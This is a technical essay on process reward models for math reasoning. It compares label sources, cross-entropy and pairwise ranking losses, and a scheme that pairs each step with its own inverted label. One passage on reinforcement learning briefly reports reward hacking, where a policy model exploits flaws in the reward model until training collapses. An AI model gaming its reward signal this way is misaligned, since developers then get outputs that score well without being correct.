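# Continuous step scores from correct/incorrect labels: pairwise ranking losses and inverted labels in process reward models

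## Scoring the steps of a solution when labels say only correct or incorrect

A process reward model (PRM) scores every step of a solution. Developers usually make one by fine-tuning a large language model on worked solutions, most often in mathematics, whose steps are nearly always labeled either 1 (correct) or 0 (incorrect). People want continuous scores from the finished model so they can tell which of two plausible steps is better, and sometimes by how much. One proposed way to get such scores from binary labels is a pairwise ranking loss, which trains a model on comparisons between two items. How much this loss can add depends on what ordinary training already achieves.

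Suppose a language model has to solve 3(x + 2) = 21 and writes three steps:

1. "3x + 6 = 21" (label 1)
2. "3x = 15" (label 1)
3. "x = 6" (label 0)

The last division is wrong; x is 5. A step's prefix is the problem plus all the steps before that step, so the prefix of "x = 6" is the original equation and two correct steps. A PRM scores each step given its prefix, and might output 0.98, 0.95 and 0.30 for these three steps.

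An outcome reward model gives one score to the whole solution. Its training label for this solution would be a single 0, which doesn't show that the error is in the division. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) describes this as a credit-assignment problem, because the outcome model has to learn where incorrect solutions went wrong without being given the location, while a PRM gets the location with the label. Conversely, a solution that reaches the right answer through bad reasoning gets a 1, and that label covers the bad reasoning too. The two models are otherwise similar. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) explains that an outcome reward model commonly makes a prediction at every token, but all the tokens share the label of the whole solution, whereas a PRM has a separate target at the end of each step.

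### What people do with the scores

In best-of-N, a language model samples N solutions and the user keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. Each solution needs a single score, so Lightman and colleagues multiply its step probabilities, which gives 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.30 ≈ 0.28 for the example. Taking the minimum instead made little difference. Choosing among 1,860 samples per problem, their PRM picked a solution with the right final answer for 78.2% of 500 held-out problems from MATH, a dataset of competition mathematics. On recent science and mathematics exam questions, with 100 samples each, it reached 72.9%, against 63.8% for an outcome reward model and 61.3% for a majority vote. The two reward models were trained on different data, which may explain part of the gap between them, but a smaller experiment with matched data also favoured step labels.

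Guided search applies the PRM earlier, to unfinished solutions, and drops the weak branches. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) describes such a system for writing software tests, which keeps the three highest-scoring paths at each search step. The gains depend a lot on the model that writes the solutions. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) trained a PRM without correctness labels. Tree search with this PRM beat majority voting by 6.9 percentage points for a one-billion-parameter language model but made results worse for larger models.

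The third use is reinforcement learning, where the step score becomes a reward for training the model that writes the solutions. This is the riskiest of the three uses because that model can learn to exploit flaws in the PRM, which is called reward hacking. When Gadetsky and colleagues used a PRM with human step labels as the only reward for a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, training collapsed in fewer than 50 iterations. Training a 1.5-billion-parameter model lasted several hundred iterations. Just before training collapsed, that model solved 74.7% of a standard test set, compared with 70.0% after training on final-answer checks alone.

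Best-of-N requires only that scores correctly order finished solutions to the same problem. Search requires the correct order among unfinished solutions, whose prefixes may differ. Reinforcement learning uses the score values themselves, so their scale matters as well as their order.

### Where the binary labels come from

Step labels mostly come from human annotators or from the outcomes of sampled continuations, according to *LeanPRM* (2026). The standard human-labelled dataset is PRM800K (Lightman et al., 2023), which has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Annotators marked each step positive, negative or neutral, using neutral for steps that were valid but did not help much. The researchers then counted neutral as positive, which makes the labels binary, with about 73% of the steps correct. They chose almost all the solutions with a procedure that favoured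 wrong solutions the current PRM rated highly, because labels on those would improve it the most.

Annotators stopped at the first wrong step because later steps may apply valid algebra to a wrong value, and it is then unclear whether those steps are correct (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024, *ProcessBench*). As Duan, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning*, a solution's labels are therefore either all ones or a run of ones followed by a zero. The three-step example is of the second kind.

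Human marks are expensive. *Math-Shepherd* (2023) introduced the common substitute, which needs only the right final answer to each problem. A language model takes the solution up to and including a given step and finishes it N times. If k of the N completions end in the right answer, the two usual labels, with formulas as in *Towards Inference-time Scaling for Continuous Space Reasoning* (2025), are

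$$y_{\text{hard}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } k \geq 1 \\ 0 & \text{if } k = 0 \end{cases} \qquad\qquad y_{\text{soft}} = \frac{k}{N}.$$

If seven of eight completions from the correct step "3x = 15" reach x = 5, the hard label is 1 but the soft label is only 0.875. If one of eight completions from the incorrect step "x = 6" checks the answer against the equation, finds the mistake and ends with x = 5, the soft label is 0.125, which seems reasonable. The hard label is again 1, which wrongly marks the step as correct.

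Such errors can be common. If the completing model recovers from a wrong step 10% of the time, at least one of eight completions succeeds with probability 1 − 0.9⁸, or about 57%, so the wrong step gets a hard label of 1 more often than not. The reverse error occurs on hard problems. If the completing model succeeds only 5% of the time even from a correct step, all eight completions fail with probability 0.95⁸, or about 66%, and the correct step gets a 0. Soft labels don't jump from 0 to 1 on a single success, but they are noisy. At a true success rate of one half, the share of eight completions that succeed has a standard error of about 0.18.

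*Math-Shepherd* chose hard labels because two special tokens could then represent them in an ordinary language-model training pipeline. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* uses different cut-offs. It labels most steps by how the success rate changes from the previous step, and uses a threshold of 0.5 for first steps. In a manual check of 450 of its labels, people corrected 46.

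### How the label sources compared in January 2025

ProcessBench is one of two benchmarks often used to compare PRMs. It consists of 3,400 solutions to math problems in which experts marked the earliest wrong step, if any. A model has to find that step or conclude that there is none. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the model's accuracy on solutions with an error and its accuracy on solutions without one.

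*PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) tests finer distinctions with 6,216 problems and 83,456 step labels. A language model created most of the problems by planting errors in correct solutions from PRM800K. The nine categories include redundant steps, circular reasoning, contradictions between steps and missing premises.

The most informative comparison of label sources is in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team. The team trained PRMs on hard labels from sampled completions, on the verdicts of a large language model judge, and on PRM800K, then tested each on ProcessBench and on best-of-8 selection across seven mathematics benchmarks.

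| Source of step labels | Training samples | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled completions (Math-Shepherd's data) | 440,000 | 64.3 | 28.9 |
| Sampled completions (Qwen's data) | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| Language-model judge (same Qwen data) | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| Human annotators (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |

On ProcessBench, the PRM trained on PRM800K's human labels scored highest with the least data. The PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's data mostly accepted solutions whether or not they had errors. On the hardest subset, it correctly judged 95.0% of the error-free solutions but only 4.0% of the flawed ones. Only the judge's labels and the 860,000-sample completion labels cover the same solutions, so only the 6.4-point gap between them isolates the effect of the labels. PRM800K also differs in its problems and in the model that wrote the solutions,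 which may explain some of its lead.

The best-of-8 column ranks the four PRMs in nearly the reverse order, and none of them beats a plain majority vote, which scores 66.2. This column deserves less weight in judging step scores because best-of-N checks only final answers. Zheng and colleagues found that 51.8% of the solutions with correct answers in their hardest subset contained a wrong step, and a PRM loses points for rightly rejecting those solutions. Best-of-N also barely separates PRMs that differ greatly in how well they find errors. In the best-of-8 tests of Gadetsky and colleagues, Math-Shepherd's PRM averaged 60.4 and the Qwen team's best 7-billion-parameter PRM averaged 60.6, while the two PRMs' ProcessBench scores are 31.5 and 73.5.

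Zhang and colleagues compared hard labels, trained with cross-entropy, with soft labels, trained with squared error. In a first trial with eight completions per step, both PRMs scored 40.2 on ProcessBench. They then made 3 million samples and kept the 1.5 million where the completions and the judge agreed on where the error was. The two kinds of label again did about equally well on the full set, but hard labels did clearly better on the filtered set. Results got steadily worse as the threshold for a hard label of 1 rose from "any completion succeeds" towards "seven of eight".

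They argue that a step is either correct or not, so a label of 0.875 on a flawless step is noise. That is plausible, but the filter probably helped the hard labels. It kept only the samples whose hard labels agreed with a judge, and it left all the sampling noise in the soft labels on those samples. The result is therefore good evidence for hard labels in this pipeline and weaker evidence against graded targets in general. With hard labels and the filter, the team's released 7B and 72B PRMs scored 73.5 and 78.3 on ProcessBench.

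### Two losses

Most PRMs train on one labelled step at a time. The model computes a logit *s*, an unbounded score, and the sigmoid function σ(*s*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)) turns it into a probability *p*. For a step with label *y*, the binary cross-entropy is

$$L_{\text{BCE}} = -\big[\,y \log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\,\big], \qquad p = \sigma(s),$$

or in words, minus the log of the probability given to the true label. If the PRM gives "x = 6" a logit of 1, then *p* is 0.731, the true label 0 has probability 0.269, and the loss is −log 0.269 ≈ 1.31. This is a pointwise loss, since it involves one item and its own label.

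The pairwise alternative comes from the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that item A beats item B is the sigmoid of A's score minus B's score. Lambert derives the usual training loss from it as the negative log-likelihood of the observed preference:

$$L_{\text{BT}} = -\log \sigma(s_A - s_B),$$

where A is the preferred item. The difference *s_A* − *s_B* is the margin. If "3x = 15" has a score of 2 and "x = 6" a score of 1, and the first is the preferred item, the margin is 1 and the loss is −log σ(1) ≈ 0.31. The loss falls as the margin grows, whatever the two scores are individually.

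Preference data for chatbots come in pairs because annotators compare two answers to the same prompt. Each step label describes a single step, so using the Bradley-Terry loss requires first deciding what to compare each step with. The two steps just compared, for instance, have different prefixes, and it isn't obvious that their scores should be comparable.

### What a classifier's score already measures

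Binary labels do not force binary scores. Consider a large group of training steps that the model cannot tell apart, and let *q* be the share of them with label 1. If the model gives them all the probability *p*, its average loss is

$$-q\log p - (1-q)\log(1-p).$$

The derivative is zero where *q*/*p* = (1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*), which means *p* = *q*. If 70% of the labels in a group are 1, training pushes the output towards 0.7, even though each label is 0 or 1. Real PRMs only approximate this. Lightman and colleagues found that theirs was biased towards positive labels, and when they used it to label data for smaller models, they counted a step as wrong if its probability of being negative exceeded 20%.

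Ordinary cross-entropy training already yields a continuous score, but what the score measures depends on where the labels came from. With human labels, it estimates the probability that an annotator would accept the step. With soft labels, it estimates *v*, the chance that the completing model reaches the right answer from that step. With hard labels from eight completions, it estimates the chance that at least one of the eight succeeds, which is 1 − (1 − *v*)⁸. This is 0.57 when *v* is 0.1 and 0.996 when *v* is 0.5, so a step from which the model succeeds half the time gets nearly the same target as one from which it always succeeds. In all three cases, a score of 0.7 expresses either uncertainty about a yes-or-no fact or a forecast, and doesn't mean that the step is 70% correct.

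Zhang and colleagues distinguish judging a step from forecasting success, and reserve the name "value model" for a model that forecasts. They also show that the difference affects how best to score a whole solution. In best-of-8 selection, the product or minimum of the step scores worked better for PRMs trained on human or judge labels, while the last step's score alone worked better for PRMs trained on sampled completions, as one would expect if each of their scores is already a forecast for the whole solution.

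To locate an error, users typically report the first step that scores below 0.5, as in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026). If a PRM gives the three example steps 0.90, 0.45 and 0.10, it ranks both correct steps above the incorrect one, but the first step below 0.5 is "3x = 15", which is correct. This counts as a miss on ProcessBench. A PRM can also put every step on the right side of 0.5 and still be useless for choosing between two correct steps. A pairwise loss works directly on the order of the scores, so ranking is where it might improve on cross-entropy.

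### Cross-entropy in late 2026

Pointwise training on binary labels is still used, even when graded signals are available. *SPRM* (Bao, Ip and colleagues, November 2026) trains a small model to predict from a whole solution whether its final answer is right, then divides that prediction among the steps to give each a real-valued credit. A second continuous signal measures how often similar steps occur in successful solutions, relative to the average. The researchers convert each signal to 1 if it is above zero and 0 otherwise, then train the PRM on these labels with binary cross-entropy. Credits of 0.01 and 0.5 therefore become the same label. The PRM's final score is continuous again because it is a weighted mix of two predicted probabilities.

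SPRM scores 60.0 on ProcessBench and 62.4 on PRMBench, where human annotators score 83.8. That is good for a PRM with 4 billion parameters and no step labels, and it beats every other open PRM in the paper's ProcessBench table. The table leaves out the Qwen team's 7-billion-parameter PRM, which had reached 73.5 almost two years earlier with far more supervision. Bao and colleagues ran ablations on the source of the credit, a filter that discards doubtful credits, and the mixing weight. No run in their main ablation table keeps the sizes of the credits, so the table cannot show whether binarization hurt performance.

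## Pairing each step with its own inverted label

Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) argue in *PSPO* that step labels rule out pairwise training of PRMs. Their annotators mark each step −1, 0 or 1 and never compare two steps, so the Bradley-Terry model "cannot be employed". Instead, they train a classifier over the three marks with cross-entropy and use the probability of the positive mark as the step's reward.

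Although nobody compared two steps, an annotator who marks "x = 6" with a 0 has chosen between two labels for that step. This choice can serve as a preference, with the step and its true label preferred to the same step with the opposite label. Every labelled step yields exactly one such inverted-label pair, with no new annotation.

Making the losing item artificially is an old idea. *A Primer on Neural Network Models for Natural Language Processing* (2015) describes tasks in which researchers have only positive examples and create negatives by corrupting them, for instance by altering part of a true fact. They then train a model to score the original above the corrupted version. With inverted labels, the corrupted part is the label. A binary label can be corrupted in only one way, so there are no negatives to choose between and no harder ones to look for. Most pairwise losses for PRMs, as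 described in *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025), instead compare two candidate steps or two partial solutions.

### The loss and the procedure

Let *a* be a step and *y* its label. The scorer gives a number *s*(*a*, *y*) to a step together with a label. It also reads the prefix, which the formulas leave out to stay short. The loss for one step is

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(s(a, y) - s(a, 1-y)\big).$$

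The label gap is the score of the step marked correct minus the score of the same step marked incorrect:

$$g(a) = s(a, 1) - s(a, 0).$$

If the true label is 1, the margin is *g*, and if the true label is 0, the margin is −*g*. From data to inference, the procedure is:

1. Take each labelled step with its prefix, up to and including the first wrong step of the solution.
2. Score the step with its true label and with the opposite label.
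3. Compute the loss from the difference and update the model.
4. For a new step, whose true label is unknown, score it once as correct and once as incorrect. The label gap is the step's continuous score, and σ(*g*) turns it into a probability.

Suppose the scorer gives "x = 6" a score of 2 when marked correct and 1 when marked incorrect, so the label gap is 1. The true label is 0 (incorrect), so the margin is 1 − 2 = −1 and the loss is −log σ(−1) ≈ 1.31. Binary cross-entropy also gave 1.31 for this step at a logit of 1, because this pairwise loss equals binary cross-entropy with the label gap as the logit.

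How much the procedure adds depends on how the model computes *s*. There are three natural designs, plus a variant that uses a different training method.

### Two logits from one forward pass

In the simplest design, the model reads the prefix and the step once and outputs two logits, *z*₁ for "correct" and *z*₀ for "incorrect". Most PRMs already look like this. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) describes the conventional PRM as one that outputs two scores, one for each label, and Gadetsky and colleagues get theirs from a small two-layer network on top of the language model. A softmax turns the two logits into a probability that the step is correct:

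$$p = \frac{e^{z_1}}{e^{z_1} + e^{z_0}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_1 - z_0)}} = \sigma(z_1 - z_0) = \sigma(g).$$

For a step with label 1, the pairwise loss is −log σ(*g*) = −log *p*. For a step with label 0, it is −log σ(−*g*), which equals −log(1 − *p*) because σ(−*g*) = 1 − σ(*g*). These are the two cases of binary cross-entropy, so the pairwise loss and binary cross-entropy have the same gradient with respect to every parameter. Training with either loss on the same data in the same order gives the same model.

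The gradients confirm this. *COPR* (2023) gives the gradient of the pairwise ranking loss as −(1 − σ(*m*)) with respect to the preferred score, where *m* is the margin, and 1 − σ(*m*) with respect to the other score. For a step with label 1, these are *p* − 1 on *z*₁ and 1 − *p* on *z*₀, the same as the gradients of softmax cross-entropy.

Trying this may still produce small differences, which come from the surrounding design. For example, the comparison may be with a PRM that has a single logit. With two logits, each update raises one and lowers the other, so under plain gradient descent the output layer's gap moves twice as fast as a single logit would at the same learning rate, which is a change in step size.

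The other arises when the two logits belong to words in a language model's vocabulary. Lambert explains that PRMs traditionally keep the language-modelling head and compute cross-entropy only at the end of each step. That cross-entropy runs over the whole vocabulary. If *M* is the total probability of the two label words, the probability of the true one is *M* times its share of the two, and so

$$L_{\text{vocabulary}} = L_{\text{pair}} - \log M.$$

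The extra term trains the model to answer with one of the two label words. If the model puts half its probability on other words, the term adds 0.69 to the loss, whichever label is right. The pairwise loss lacks this term. Leaving it out does no harm as long as the user reads only the two label logits instead of sampling a verdict.

The equality also answers the *PSPO* objection, because two-class cross-entropy is already a Bradley-Terry loss with the labels as competitors. With the three marks that Li and colleagues use, pairing the true mark with each of the other two gives a different loss from three-way cross-entropy. Both losses are still lowest when the difference between any two logits is the log of the ratio of those marks' probabilities.

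### A published PRM close to this design

Chi and Wang (2026) come closest to the recipe in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*. They start from a chain of symbolic logic that a prover has verified, alter one step, recompute everything after it, and check that the altered step doesn't follow from its prefix. They then translate both chains into ordinary language. Their PRM reads a prefix and a candidate step and scores the words "true" and "false". They train it with a pairwise ranking loss on the two scores.

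They trained on 20,000 such instances and tested best-of-8 selection on seven logic benchmarks. Compared with using the untrained base model as the scorer, training raised the average score from 0.528 to 0.591 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.567 to 0.615 for Qwen-2.5-7B. On ProcessBench, the Llama model's F1 rose from 4.1 to 19.2, still below the 28.9 of the PRM that the Qwen team trained on *Math-Shepherd*'s data.

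Chi and Wang give no formula for the loss and no run with cross-entropy, so its effect can't be separated from that of the data and the fine-tuning. If the loss subtracts the two label scores of one step, the proof above implies that cross-entropy over the two words would have worked exactly as well. But the loss might instead compare different steps, since they also say that valid steps should receive higher scores than invalid ones. The comparison with majority voting is also unreliable. They report a majority-vote average of 0.574 for Llama, but the seven scores they list average 0.609, which would put voting ahead of the PRM. One of those seven is also higher than the score of an oracle that picks a right answer whenever any of the eight candidates has one, so at least one entry must be wrong.

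No published experiment seems to compare the inverted-label loss with cross-entropy on the same model and data. Such an experiment would be pointless for the two-logit design. The discussion of the other designs below is based on the algebra of the losses.

### The label written into the input

A chatbot reward model reads a prompt and a response and outputs a single number. Someone with training code for such a model can reuse it by using the prefix and step as the prompt, and "this step is correct" and "this step is incorrect" as the two responses. The scorer then runs once for each label.

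As a function of the label gap, the loss is the same as before, so the best possible gap is also the same. The trouble comes at inference. It is tempting to score each new step with "this step is correct" and stop there, since that is how people use a chatbot reward model. But adding any number *c*(*a*) to both scores of a step leaves the gap and the loss unchanged. Training therefore determines the gap and nothing else. For example:

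| Step | Score as "correct" | Score as "incorrect" | Label gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| "3x = 15" | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| "x = 6" | 7 | 6 | 1 |

The correct step has the larger label gap, but the wrong step, "x = 6", has the higher score when labeled "correct", 7 to 5. Subtracting 10 from both scores of "x = 6" would reverse the order of the "correct" scores without changing the training loss.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that the zero level of any Bradley-Terry reward model is arbitrary for each prompt. This is often harmless for chatbots, because best-of-N compares answers to the same prompt, and those answers share the same unknown offset. With inverted labels, each step is its own prompt, so comparing any two steps, even two candidates for the same next step, means comparing across prompts.

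*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends adding a calibration layer when an application needs probabilities from a Bradley-Terry reward. That wouldn't help with the single score here, because a layer that maps higher scores to higher probabilities still ranks 7 above 5, which is the wrong order. Taking the difference removes the offset, and σ(*g*) is then the model's probability that the label is 1.

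How far the offset drifts in practice is an empirical question. The loss pushes the two scores by equal amounts in opposite directions. If both started at zero and nothing connected them, they would stay at *g*/2 and −*g*/2, and either could serve as the step's score. In a language model the two inputs share nearly all their computation, so an update to one score also moves the other, usually not by the opposite amount. A small penalty on the squared sum of the two scores would keep them roughly symmetric. Subtracting one score from the other is safer, and it takes little extra compute if the label comes last, because the two inputs then differ only in their final words and the model can reuse its computation for the prefix and the step.

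A user who scores a whole solution in one sequence must also choose which labels to write after the earlier steps. Gadetsky and colleagues, who score steps with an untrained language model, write a plus sign after every earlier step and then compare the probabilities of a plus and a minus after the current one. This suits data whose labels stop at the first error, because every step before the one being scored is correct. After an error, however, this method labels a wrong step as correct, and it scores the later steps in a context that never appears in such training data.

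### All the labels of a solution at once

The scorer could also read a whole solution with all its labels, and the rejected item could be the same solution with every label inverted. This takes two scores per solution instead of the previous design's two per step, but it damages the training signal.

Suppose the score of a labelled solution is the sum of the scores of its labelled steps. The margin *M* of the pair is then the sum of the step margins *m*₁, *m*₂ and so on, and

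$$L = -\log\sigma(M), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial m_t} = -\big(1-\sigma(M)\big) \quad \text{for every step } t.$$

The right-hand side doesn't depend on *t*. All steps share one gradient factor, however well or badly the model scores each of them.

Let the three steps of the example have label gaps of 4, 3 and 1. The model is right about the first two steps and wrong about "x = 6", to which it gives a 73% chance of being correct. The third label is 0, so the third margin is −1 and the total is 4 + 3 − 1 = 6. The sizes of the gradients on the step margins are:

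| Step | Label | Label gap | Per-step cross-entropy | All labels inverted at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "3x + 6 = 21" | 1 | 4 | 0.018 | 0.0025 |
| "3x = 15" | 1 | 3 | 0.047 | 0.0025 |
| "x = 6" | 0 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.0025 |

Per-step cross-entropy gives the largest gradient to the step that the model gets wrong. Inverting all labels at once makes that step's gradient about 300 times smaller, because the two easy steps already make the total margin large and positive. Each additional easy step shrinks the gradient further. Conversely, if "x = 6" had a label gap of 10, the total margin would be −3, and all three steps would get a gradient of 0.95, including the two that need no correction.

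Labels that stop at the first error make the comparison easier still. A sequence of two or more such labels always starts with a 1, since a wrong first step would have ended it, so its inversion always starts with a 0. A scorer that takes the full label sequence as input can pick the true one from its first label, regardless of the mathematics. Summed step scores allow nearly the same shortcut. A large gap between the scores for the two labels on first steps ranks almost every pair correctly, failing only on solutions whose first step is wrong. In the example, the rejected sequence is "incorrect, incorrect, correct", which an annotator who stops at the first error could not produce.

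One repair is to invert a single label at a time. If scores are summed, the other steps' scores cancel, so the margin is *m*ₜ and the loss is again per-step cross-entropy. Another repair is to compare only label sequences that could occur. Gadetsky and colleagues describe a supervised PRM as a distribution over the position of the first error, in which the probability of an error at step 3 is the probability that steps 1 and 2 are correct times the probability that step 3 is not. With the gaps above, the four possibilities (an error at step 1, 2 or 3, or none) have probabilities of 0.018, 0.047, 0.252 and 0.684. The first error is at step 3, so the loss is −log 0.252 ≈ 1.38, which is also the sum of the three per-step cross-entropies, 0.02 + 0.05 + 1.31. A PRM can therefore learn from whole solutions without losing the signal for each step, if the alternatives are plausible labelings.

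### Direct preference optimization on verdict tokens

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. As the reward, it uses how much more probable a response is under the model being trained than under a frozen copy, called the reference. To apply DPO to inverted labels, one asks the model whether a step is correct and treats the true verdict as the preferred response and the opposite verdict as the rejected one.

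Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, write DPO as a logistic loss on the difference between the two responses' log-ratios, multiplied by a constant β. When each response is a single word, this simplifies. Let ℓ be the model's verdict log-odds, the log of the probability of "correct" divided by that of "incorrect", and let ℓ_ref be the same quantity for the reference. The loss is

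$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\pm\,\beta\,(\ell - \ell_{\text{ref}})\big),$$

with a plus for steps labelled 1 and a minus for steps labelled 0. This is binary cross-entropy once more, with β(ℓ − ℓ_ref) as the logit. If β is 1 and the reference gives both verdicts equal probability, it is exactly the two-logit loss.

In other cases the reference changes the course of training. At the start ℓ equals ℓ_ref, so the logit is 0 and the loss is 0.69 for every step. A step the model already classifies correctly and confidently gets as large a gradient as one it misclassifies. With plain cross-entropy, the initial gradient depends on the model's initial prediction, so a correct step with log-odds of 3 starts with a gradient of only 0.047. This seems to be a reason to prefer cross-entropy when the base model is already fairly good at mathematics.

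With a reference model, the graded score is also no longer the verdict probability but β(ℓ − ℓ_ref), which requires keeping the reference model to compute. The loss is lowest when this quantity equals the true log-odds that the step is correct. If β = 0.1, the reference gives even odds, and 70% of a group of steps are correct, the true log-odds are 0.85. ℓ should then rise to 8.5, which makes the probability of "correct" 0.9998. For a group with 30% correct steps, that probability ends at 0.0002. The verdict probabilities therefore look like those of a binary judge, even though β(ℓ − ℓ_ref) still separates the groups by degree.

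Published uses of DPO for verification don't pair a step with its own inverted label. *V-STaR* (2024) pairs every correct solution to a problem with every incorrect one, trains a verifier on these pairs, and ranks new solutions by their likelihood under it. This verifier outperformed verifiers in the style of outcome reward models when both used the same low-compute fine-tuning method. Because the pairs contain whole solutions, the result is not evidence for or against pairing a step's correct label with its inverted one.

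*CoVerRL* (Pan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to this pairing. It trains one model both to solve problems and to check the solutions, using reinforcement learning to reward it for accepting the most common answer and rejecting a rare one. In an appendix, Pan and colleagues argue that this is roughly equivalent to DPO with the verdict "correct" on the common answer as the winner and the same verdict on the rare answer as the loser. But their argument depends on treating the gradient of log P(wrong) as minus the gradient of log P(correct). By their own exact formula, the two differ in size by a factor of *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of "correct". This factor is 1 at *p* = 0.5 and 9 at *p* = 0.9.

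Without the approximation, their expected update for a single answer is

$$\sqrt{p(1-p)}\;\nabla\big[\log P(\text{true verdict}) - \log P(\text{opposite verdict})\big],$$

which is the update for an inverted-label pair with an unusual weight. For a correct answer, cross-entropy would have 1 − *p* in place of the square root. When the model gives that answer only a 1% chance of being correct, cross-entropy applies a weight of 0.99 and the square root a weight of 0.10, so the confident mistakes get much less correction. The resulting verifier was nonetheless good. On 500 competition problems, the verification accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 54.0% to 86.5%. The model was also learning to solve the problems and wrote out its reasoning before each verdict, so this is evidence for the whole system.

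### Verdicts written out as text

A PRM can also be a text generator that writes its labels. Adak, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025), in *AURA*, built one to judge reasoning about everyday situations, such as whether a driver should answer a text message. They kept the language-modelling head, added two control tokens to mark positive and negative labels, and trained the model, without any pairing, to write two binary labels for each step, one for incoherence and one for unsafe assumptions. On a test set with balanced classes, F1 was 0.88 for coherence and 0.82 for safety. The existing reward models they tested scored at most 0.68 and 0.65, though none had been trained on this kind of data.

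Adak and colleagues rank whole solutions by adding up both labels over all steps and dividing by the number of steps. If the sum uses the written labels, a seven-step solution can get only 15 different scores, so ties among eight candidates are likely. Training a model to write the true label already trains its label gap, by the vocabulary formula above, so a user can instead get a continuous score from the probabilities of the two label tokens before the model picks one.

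This works only if the verdict comes before any written reasoning. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) examined a language-model judge that wrote an explanation and then a verdict. Across 279 responses, the probability of the chosen verdict word had a median of 1.000 and never fell below 0.99998, because the explanation had already determined the verdict. A model that reasons first can still give a graded score if the user samples several explanations and counts how often each verdict follows, but this takes several times as much compute.

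Vocabularies contain many variants of a word, with and without capitals or a leading space, so people often add up the probabilities of all tokens that match a pattern. A loose pattern can also match unrelated words. In *Auditing the Judge* (2026), a search for tokens beginning with "no" matched 765 entries in the vocabulary of Google's Gemma 3, including "November". Across the six combinations of model and dataset tested there, choosing loose or exact matching changed the chance that a correct item outranks an incorrect one by about 0.001 at most. Still, exact matching takes no extra work and keeps unrelated words out of the total.

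### What the label gap measures

Let *q* be the share of correct labels among steps that the model can't tell apart. As with ordinary cross-entropy, the average loss is lowest when σ(*g*) = *q*, so

$$g = \log\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

The label gap estimates the log-odds that a step is labelled correct. A gap of 0 corresponds to a probability of 50%, a gap of 2 to 88%, and a gap of 4 to 98%.

It would be easy to credit the pairing for this continuous score, but the credit belongs to the shape of the loss. Tang and colleagues show that DPO is one of a family of losses that apply different functions to the same difference. Two other members use a squared loss, (*m* − 1)², and a hinge loss, max(0, 1 − *m*), which is also the margin-based ranking loss in *A Primer on Neural Network Models for Natural Language Processing*. Applied to inverted-label pairs, with *m* as the margin, they have different best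 label gaps:

| Loss on the margin | Best label gap | *q* = 0.6 | *q* = 0.7 | *q* = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | log(*q*/(1 − *q*)) | 0.41 | 0.85 | 2.94 |
| Squared | 2*q* − 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Hinge | 1 if *q* > 0.5, −1 if *q* < 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The hinge loss is also a pairwise ranking loss, but on these pairs it turns binary labels back into binary scores. The squared loss keeps the scores graded and bounded, which can be useful. As Tang and colleagues point out, the logistic loss makes predictions grow without limit when the preferred and rejected items are perfectly separable. A PRM large enough to memorize its training steps can separate them perfectly because each step occurs with only one label, so nothing stops the gap from growing. The scores then stay graded only to the extent that the model treats different steps alike, and it's unwise to read much into the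 difference between a gap of 8 and a gap of 12.

A low label gap means the model is confident that an annotator would reject the step. It doesn't measure how bad the error is. For the equation "3x + 6 = 21", the answers "x = 6" and "x = 600" are both certainly wrong, and a good model should give both a very low gap. If "x = 600" scores lower, it is because the error is easier to recognize. A proof that divides by an expression that might be zero may be beyond repair but still get a gap near 0, because the flaw is hard to see. Among correct steps, the easiest to check get the highest gaps. Copying the equation onto a new line will usually score higher than a clever substitution, even though copying makes no progress toward the solution.

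In an ordinary preference pair, a scorer that ignores the content gives both items the same score and is right half the time. It can do better on inverted-label pairs, because the two items carry different labels and one label is more common. If 73.1% of the steps are correct, roughly the share in PRM800K, a scorer that ignores the step can give every step a label gap of log(0.731/0.269) = 1.00. It then prefers the true label in 73.1% of pairs and lowers the average loss from 0.69 to 0.58. An accuracy of 75% on such pairs therefore shows little skill.

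Training on equal numbers of correct and incorrect steps removes this head start, but in theory it also makes every gap 1.00 lower than it would be with the original data. A gap of 0 then corresponds to a 73.1% chance that the step is correct. Adding 1.00 to each gap restores the original scale. Without this correction, reporting the first step below 0.5 as the error will flag too many steps.

Balance may matter more in reinforcement learning. When Pan and colleagues trained a verifier without balancing accepted and rejected answers, it ended up classifying nearly every solution as wrong. That run also used a different learning algorithm, so the imbalance may not have been the only cause.

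Because the label gap has no free offset, it can be compared across problems. A gap of 2 means an 88% chance of a correct label in both algebra and geometry, if the model is calibrated and label errors and shifts between prefixes don't distort the gap. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) makes the same argument for a PRM that predicts the probability of going wrong at each step, since scores with a fixed probabilistic meaning can be compared between samples on one scale. A user can therefore set one threshold for all problems, or draw more samples for the problems where every candidate scores poorly.

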